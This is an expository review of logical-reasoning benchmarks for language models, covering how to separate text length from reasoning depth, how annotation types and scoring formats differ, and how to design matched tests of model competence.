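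Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as the models giving up on proofs that are too long to follow, but the structure of the task could produce the same pattern. A model that misses just one of the 3,190 facts it needs will label the query unprovable, while it makes the opposite mistake only if it misses the one gap in the proof. Small reading errors will therefore produce far more false rejections than false proofs.

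The two smaller-generation Qwen3.5 models failed in another way, often running out of tokens before giving an answer, even at depth 10, where the input is only about 2,500 tokens long. A higher token limit might have raised their scores.

### Separating length from depth

In the main PROLONG results, depth and length increase almost together. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first tried to separate their effects with a regression, which estimates how the odds of a right answer change with each factor. Using results from four of the language models, they got a coefficient of −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the depth effect wasn't statistically significant.

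The researchers warn against concluding that length causes nearly all the errors, even though this result seems to show that. When two factors almost always change together, the data contain very little information about the effect of either alone, and a small amount of noise can shift most of the estimated effect from one to the other.

They then varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the text, and so its length, the same. They generated 50 new programs, each with a maximum depth of 10, and asked questions at several depths about each one. In the readable example, this would mean asking whether Alice may access the portal (depth 4), whether the portal is approved for her (depth 3), and whether she is verified (depth 2).

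The experiment tested four open models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B) on 600 questions. The table compares their average accuracy with their results on the original problems.

| Depth of the question | Original problems: tokens | Original problems: accuracy | Shared text: tokens | Shared text: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 83.3% |
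| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 2,604 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 2,604 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 2,604 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 2,604 | 68.3% |

The first row shows the effect of length most clearly, because a depth-0 question asks only whether a fact is in the text and needs no inference. Lengthening the text from 133 to 2,604 tokens lowered accuracy on these questions by 13.6 points. The last column shows the effect of depth with the text held constant, where moving from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17.3 points.

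Together these drops come to 30.9 points, close to the 29.4-point drop between depths 0 and 10 in the original problems. By this estimate, a little under half of the original decline came from the longer text and the rest from the extra reasoning. The bottom row is a useful check, because the two kinds of problem have almost the same length and depth there and their accuracy differs by only 1.5 points.

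A regression on the new data gives similar results. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.58 (coefficient −0.54), and an increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplies them by 0.70 (coefficient −0.36). Both coefficients are statistically significant.

The length coefficient is harder to interpret than the depth coefficient. Text length is constant within each program, so the regression estimates its effect by comparing different programs. A longer program with the same maximum depth also has more rules, and its deeper questions probably need wider proofs. Some of the apparent effect of length could therefore come from extra reasoning. The depth-0 row of the table avoids this problem because those questions need no proof.

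Depth has a similar complication, because a deeper question usually requires more facts as well as a longer chain of reasoning. The experiment therefore separates the amount of text from the amount of reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of more facts. Researchers could do so by comparing a question that needs ten facts in a single chain with one that needs ten facts in a single step.

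The experiment also can't explain GPT-5.5's decline at depth 20. It didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and its texts were about 2,600 tokens long, compared with 45,870 at depth 20. Two of the four models it tested were from the Qwen3.5 family, which tended to run out of tokens, so some of the errors in the table may be unfinished answers. Reporting those separately would make the comparison clearer.

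### Right answers in long proofs

At depth 22, GPT-5.5 named the missing fact in only 34 of its 84 correct rejections (40%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named it in about 10 of its 91 (11%).

The DeepSeek result is in one way better evidence, because the company's models show their full reasoning and not just a summary.

These explanations fit the pattern of false rejections. When GPT-5.5 rejected a provable query, it typically began the proof correctly, then claimed that a fact was missing when the text contained it. The same mistake leads to the right answer on an unprovable query, so a model that often overlooks facts will do well on unprovable queries and badly on provable ones.

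Reporting accuracy separately for provable and unprovable queries would reveal this bias. A stricter score would accept "unprovable" only if the model also named the missing fact. A program could check this because the benchmark's generator created the gap. GPT-5.5's score on the unprovable queries at depth 22 would then fall from 84% to 34%, although the model might name the fact more often if the prompt asked for it.

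TurnaboutLLM doesn't check explanations either. A model gets full credit for the right pair of testimony and evidence even if it chose the evidence based on its name. The annotators marked the exact words that conflict, so a stricter version could require the model to quote them.

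## Choosing a benchmark for a given question

This table compares seven benchmarks on the features that most affect what a score can show.

| Benchmark | Annotation | Possible answers per item | Typical length of text | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Logical form of each sentence, and all proofs | 2 or 3 | Up to about 25 short sentences | Program with sentence templates |
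| FOLIO | A formula for each sentence | 3 | 49 words | People trained in logic |
| LogiQA | Correct option only | 4 | 77 tokens, plus question and options | Chinese civil service exam, translated |
| ReClor | Correct option and question type | 4 | 156 words, including options | GMAT and LSAT exams, practice questions |
| ZebraLogic | Completed grid | 4 to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3,262 characters, including instructions | Program with clue templates |
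| TurnaboutLLM | Inference tree in English | About 120 | 1,686 words, or 44,000 with the whole story | Detective games |
| PROLONG | The text is already formal; generator code | 2 | 133 to 62,071 tokens, depending on depth | Program that writes Prolog |

Researchers measured the lengths in different units. FOLIO's 49 words is the average number of premises per story multiplied by the average premise length. The ZebraLogic figure comes from *ZebraLogicBench*, a documentation page for EvalScope, a tool that runs benchmarks. That figure includes the worked example and blank answer form that come with every puzzle. Even the shortest prompt has 2,011 characters, so the puzzles themselves are much shorter than the table suggests. Al-Negheimish and colleagues counted PROLONG's tokens with DeepSeek's tokenizer, and other models split the same text slightly differently. An exact comparison would require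 running all the texts through one tokenizer.

### The published table of ticks and crosses

Yuan and colleagues rate TurnaboutLLM and eight other datasets on six features. The eight include BIG-Bench Hard, a general collection of difficult tasks, and LogicBench, whose generated questions mostly focus on one inference rule at a time.

| Dataset | Symbolic annotation | Very long text | Large answer space | Natural scenario | Several steps | Varied reasoning |
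|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| LogiQA | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| ReClor | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| ZebraLogic | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| ProofWriter | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| FOLIO | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| PrOntoQA | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| LogicBench | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| TurnaboutLLM | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

ZebraLogic has a cross for symbolic annotation. Its program represents every clue as a formula, but the published dataset doesn't include the formulas. The dataset page, Hugging Face's *ZebraLogicBench*, lists only each puzzle's ID, size, text, solution and creation date. The instructions for the evaluation code, WildEval's *ZeroEval*, explain how to run and score models but don't mention a puzzle generator. However, the clues follow about ten templates, so a short program could turn them back into formulas. ReClor has the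 same cross, but a short program couldn't do this for its questions.

The release also has a multiple-choice version with 3,259 questions, but that version has no field for the right answer. EvalScope loads its puzzles from a dataset with "private" in its name. Anyone planning to score a model should first check that their copy includes the answers.

ZebraLogic's tick for natural scenarios is harder to defend. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that its clues could be paraphrased "to be more natural and diverse", and ProofWriter has a cross although it uses similar templates. Perhaps the column refers to the setting, since ZebraLogic's people who live in houses and drink tea are more realistic than ProofWriter's people who are blue and rough. The column is a poor guide to whether a model has to read ordinary prose.

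PrOntoQA is wrongly marked with a cross for multi-step reasoning. A comparison table in the *FOLIO* paper gives its reasoning depths as 1, 3 and 5. Yuan and colleagues seem to have confused the number of steps with the number of *kinds* of step, because they say that such datasets "typically focus on single inference rules". PrOntoQA does repeat one kind of inference, but it does so over as many as five steps.

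TurnaboutLLM and FOLIO both have a tick for symbolic annotation, but their annotations differ. FOLIO's are formulas that a solver can run, though many of them are wrong. TurnaboutLLM's are inference trees in English, which a solver can't check. Yuan and colleagues call some subjectivity in the trees "unavoidable" and plan to report annotator agreement in a later release.

Other entries depend on which version of a task people use:

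- **Answer space:** ProofWriter's cross is right for its true-or-false questions but wrong for the task of listing every conclusion. ZebraLogic's tick is wrong for its multiple-choice version.
- **Very long text:** TurnaboutLLM earns its tick with the 44,000-word prompt, but its best-known result, 45.72%, comes from the 1,686-word one.
- **Varied reasoning:** ReClor has a cross despite its 17 question types. Yuan and colleagues were probably thinking of their own seven types, which include spatial, temporal and numerical reasoning.

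TurnaboutLLM is the only dataset with six ticks, but its creators chose the table's columns. It would have had a cross in a column for whether a solver can confirm the labels, or in one for whether a program can generate new items.

### Four kinds of annotation

A single column for annotation hides differences that matter when choosing a benchmark. "Has annotation" can mean at least four things:

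| What comes with the items | What researchers can do with it | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Recalculate the labels, test translation into logic | A formula may not match its sentence | FOLIO |
| Proofs | Count steps, check intermediate conclusions | The list may leave out valid proofs | ProofWriter |
| Generator code | Make unseen items, change one feature at a time | A bug can affect thousands of items | PROLONG |
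| Human explanations | See which facts people relied on, sort errors by type | A solver can't check them | TurnaboutLLM |

Researchers can often get one kind of annotation from another. PROLONG doesn't need to include written proofs, because a Prolog interpreter can produce a record of each proof. At depth 22, the median record for a provable query has 16,812 entries. Turning an English explanation into a formula is much harder, because someone has to decide what each sentence means.

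This distinction matters most when scoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and named the lack of tests of "process credibility" as one of the main problems. A benchmark that supplies only human explanations doesn't fully solve that problem, because a person or another model still has to judge whether the model's reasoning is valid.

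### From a claim to a check

It is easier to choose a benchmark after deciding exactly what a score is supposed to show. The choice takes four steps:

1. **State the claim.** "The model is good at logic" is too vague to test. "The model's written steps follow from the premises" is specific enough.
2. **Pick the property that the claim requires.** This could be checkable proofs, a large answer space, or a long text in which the relevant facts are far apart.
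3. **List rival explanations.** Ask what else could produce a high score if the claim is false, or a low score if it is true.
4. **Run the check that separates them.** A good check gives different results depending on which explanation is right.

Completing the first three steps before seeing any results reduces the temptation to look for rival explanations only when a score is disappointing.

### Testing whether a model's steps are valid

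LogiQA and ReClor are unsuitable for a question that requires annotated proofs or formulas, because they provide neither. ProofWriter is a reasonable choice for short problems, because its complete list of proofs makes a scorer less likely to reject a valid alternative proof.

A model could get a high answer score by guessing or using a shortcut, so its proofs need a separate score. A low proof score could mean that the steps are invalid, that the model used an unexpected format, or that the checker mistranslated a step. People could find out which by reading a sample of the rejected steps. If they judge most of them valid, the checker is at fault.

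A model may give a valid proof that it didn't use to reach its answer. One test is to remove a premise the model cited and ask again. In the open-world version of the Charlie example, removing "Charlie is big" changes "Charlie is quiet" from true to unknown. A model that still answers "true" was probably not relying on that premise. A changed answer is some evidence that the model used the proof, but it isn't conclusive, since the model may have noticed the missing premise without following the rest of the proof.

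### Testing whether a model can search many possibilities

Puzzles for this question need to have a large answer space and require trial and error. Z3's conflict count estimates how much trial and error a puzzle requires. Lin and colleagues found that most models they tested struggled above about 20 conflicts. The published files don't include the counts, so researchers would have to rebuild the formulas from the clues and run Z3 themselves.

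A model could score well because it trained on many zebra puzzles. To test this, researchers could keep the constraints and replace the houses with something less familiar, such as time slots for conference talks. If accuracy drops sharply, familiarity explains part of the original score. Researchers should also compare puzzles of the same size that differ in their number of conflicts. A model that solves only those with few conflicts can follow clues forwards, but there is little evidence that it can search. If the model can run code, a high score may show only that it can translate clues for a solver.

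Low scores often have causes other than weak reasoning, such as a token limit that cuts off responses before the model answers. EvalScope's tool makes this easy to spot by reporting the number of missing answers and the average reasoning length. If many answers are missing, the test needs a higher limit before a low score is evidence of weak reasoning.

Current models are probably close to the maximum on the original 1,000 puzzles, so this test needs larger ones.

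### Testing whether a model can reason over a long document

A question tests deduction over a long text only if its answer depends on something in that text. TurnaboutLLM's annotators marked each turn as self-contained if the testimony and the descriptions of evidence and characters were enough to find the contradiction. Only the other turns need the story, and for those the annotators also marked the relevant passage.

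Researchers could therefore run the turns that aren't self-contained with the whole story, with only the marked passage, and with no story at all. These are the most informative patterns:

| Whole story | Marked passage only | No story | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model found the passage and used it |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | It missed the passage, or the other text misled it |
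| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It couldn't make the inference even with the passage |
| Right | Right | Right | It guessed well or remembered the game |

One turn proves little, because a model may get lucky once. The useful result is the share of turns that fit each pattern.

TurnaboutLLM is less suitable for testing whether a model can keep track of thousands of facts, since a contradiction usually depends on only a few. PROLONG is better for that, and a model can't already know its invented programs from a fan wiki. But success on Prolog code doesn't show that a model can do the same with a contract or a novel.

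### Why 90% on ReClor and 60% on ZebraLogic can't be compared

ReClor and ZebraLogic scores measure different things, so a model that scores 90% on ReClor and 60% on ZebraLogic isn't necessarily better at everyday arguments than at puzzles. Correcting for guessing gives 0.87 and 0.59, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

Only 46 of ReClor's 1,000 test questions ask directly for something that follows from the premises. These are the questions closest to pure deduction, and a model could get all of them wrong and still score as high as 95.4%, though that may be unlikely.

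The 60% score on ZebraLogic is just as hard to interpret without the results for each puzzle size. The benchmark's 1,000 puzzles include 320 Small and 280 Medium ones, so a model that solved all of these and nothing larger would score exactly 60%, as would a model that solved 60% of the puzzles of each size. OpenAI's o1-mini fell between these extremes, scoring 59.7% overall, 87.5% on the Small puzzles and 12.0% on the X-Large ones. If the benchmark had contained only Small puzzles, o1-mini would have scored nearly as well as the hypothetical model on ReClor.

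The formats also differ. ReClor is multiple choice, and its four options themselves contain clues, while a ZebraLogic grid with one wrong cell gets no credit.

### A matched test

A fairer test keeps the logic the same and changes only the answer format and the length of the text. Zebra puzzles are suitable because the same completed grid can be the answer in both formats. The model either picks it from four grids or fills it in. With puzzles of one size, such as four houses and three attributes, the design looks like this:

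| | Clues alone | Clues among ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four grids | 200 items | 200 items |
| Fill in the grid | 200 items | 200 items |

The extra text could be clues about other streets, where other people drink tea or keep cats. These are harder to ignore than essays about business. Every clue would name its street, so the extra ones couldn't affect the answer. The model, instructions and token limit should be the same in all four cells.

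The wrong grids need some care. Every clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle is necessary, so dropping one always allows another grid that breaks only that clue. Such grids seem like ideal wrong options. In the puzzle about Peter, Arnold and Eric, three of them are:

- the gardener and the photographer swap houses (breaks clue 3)
- Peter and Arnold swap drinks (breaks clue 5)
- Peter and Arnold swap houses and take their drinks with them (breaks clue 1)

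But a model could guess part of the answer from these options alone. Three of the four grids put Peter in house 1, and three put gardening there. Only the correct grid and the one with swapped drinks do both, so a model could reach 50% accuracy by favoring the most common placements, without reading the clues.

A better set of options would be the correct grid, the grid with hobbies swapped, the grid with drinks swapped, and the grid with both swapped. Each disputed value then appears in exactly two grids, and none of the four stands out. Testing a model on the options alone could confirm that they contain no other hints to the answer.

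The number of items determines how small a difference the test can detect. These are the 95% margins when accuracy is near 50% and each cell has its own 200 puzzles:

| Result | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one cell | 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) | 6.9 points |
| Difference between two cells | 6.9 × √2 | 9.8 points |
| Whether length matters more in one format than in the other | 6.9 × 2 | 13.9 points |

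A five-point difference between two cells could therefore easily be chance. Using the same 200 puzzles in every cell usually gives a smaller margin of error, because researchers can compare results puzzle by puzzle. For example, if a model solves 30 puzzles only in the short version and 10 only in the long version, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of about 6.

Researchers also need to correct for guessing before they compare the two formats. Any remaining gap would be a real effect of the format, since checking four grids against the clues is usually easier than building one.

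This test can show how much changing only the format or the length affects a model's score. It can't make ReClor and ZebraLogic scores comparable, because most ReClor questions can't be rewritten as grid puzzles.

### Competence-based evaluation

Matched items can also vary the wording and size of a problem while keeping the rule the same. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has a competence only if it answers every version correctly.

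The main test is about people standing in a line. An item with *n* people has *n* − 1 comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The sizes double from 4 people to 1,024, with 200 items at each size. A program makes an equivalent version of each item by reversing some comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling the order.

For each pair of versions, both answers are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. The table shows results over all sizes. Models that can reason at length before answering had that ability turned off or set to the minimum.

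| Model | Original version right | Equivalent version right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so Qwen3.5-9B did only slightly better than that.

GPT-5-mini's results show why the third column is useful. The model got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy is almost the same on both versions. Judged by accuracy alone, it would look insensitive to wording. With scores of 70% and 72%, the share of pairs with both right could be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

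Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with wording, because the OpenAI models ran at a setting that makes answers vary from one run to the next. Asking each question twice with the same wording would show how many answers change anyway.

The choice of words had a large effect on some models. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2% with the new words, so which of these two models ranks higher depends on the words a benchmark uses.

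Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original versions with reasoning turned off and 99.9% with reasoning set to high. It did worse on a separate set of items with 2,048 people, scoring 94.0% on the original versions and 65.0% on the equivalent ones. The program used a different method to choose which comparisons to reverse in that set, so the drop may not be due to length.

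The line-up task also requires less reasoning than it seems. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front is never behind anyone. A single comparison that mentions Amy therefore shows which end she is at, even with 1,024 people. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Increasing the number of people tests how much text a model can handle, not how many reasoning steps it can chain together.

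They conclude that even strong models fail the competence condition. That is true but not very informative, because the condition allows no mistakes, and a careful person would also make some in a list of 1,023 comparisons. It is more useful to know where the errors begin and whether they depend on the wording.

A smaller experiment used "if … then" rules about invented words, which are closer to ProofWriter's problems. The program wrote each rule with either the conditions first ("If a and b, then c") or the conclusion first ("c holds whenever a and b hold"). With 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of chance on the original wording. Consistency between wordings is a poor substitute for accuracy. Across all sizes, Qwen3.5-27B had the same result on both wordings for 82.0% of pairs, but it was wrong both times in 26.6% of pairs.

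Jiang and Zhai also tested whether training on similar problems carries over to new wording. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on six other relations, such as seniority and order of arrival. It reached 100% on those relations, but its accuracy on "in front of" rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%, so a perfect score on familiar wording can be a very poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar wording. Reinforcement learning on a different set of relations, which also excluded "in front of", raised accuracy on it to 81.2%. The two methods can't be compared directly because they used different data and amounts of training.
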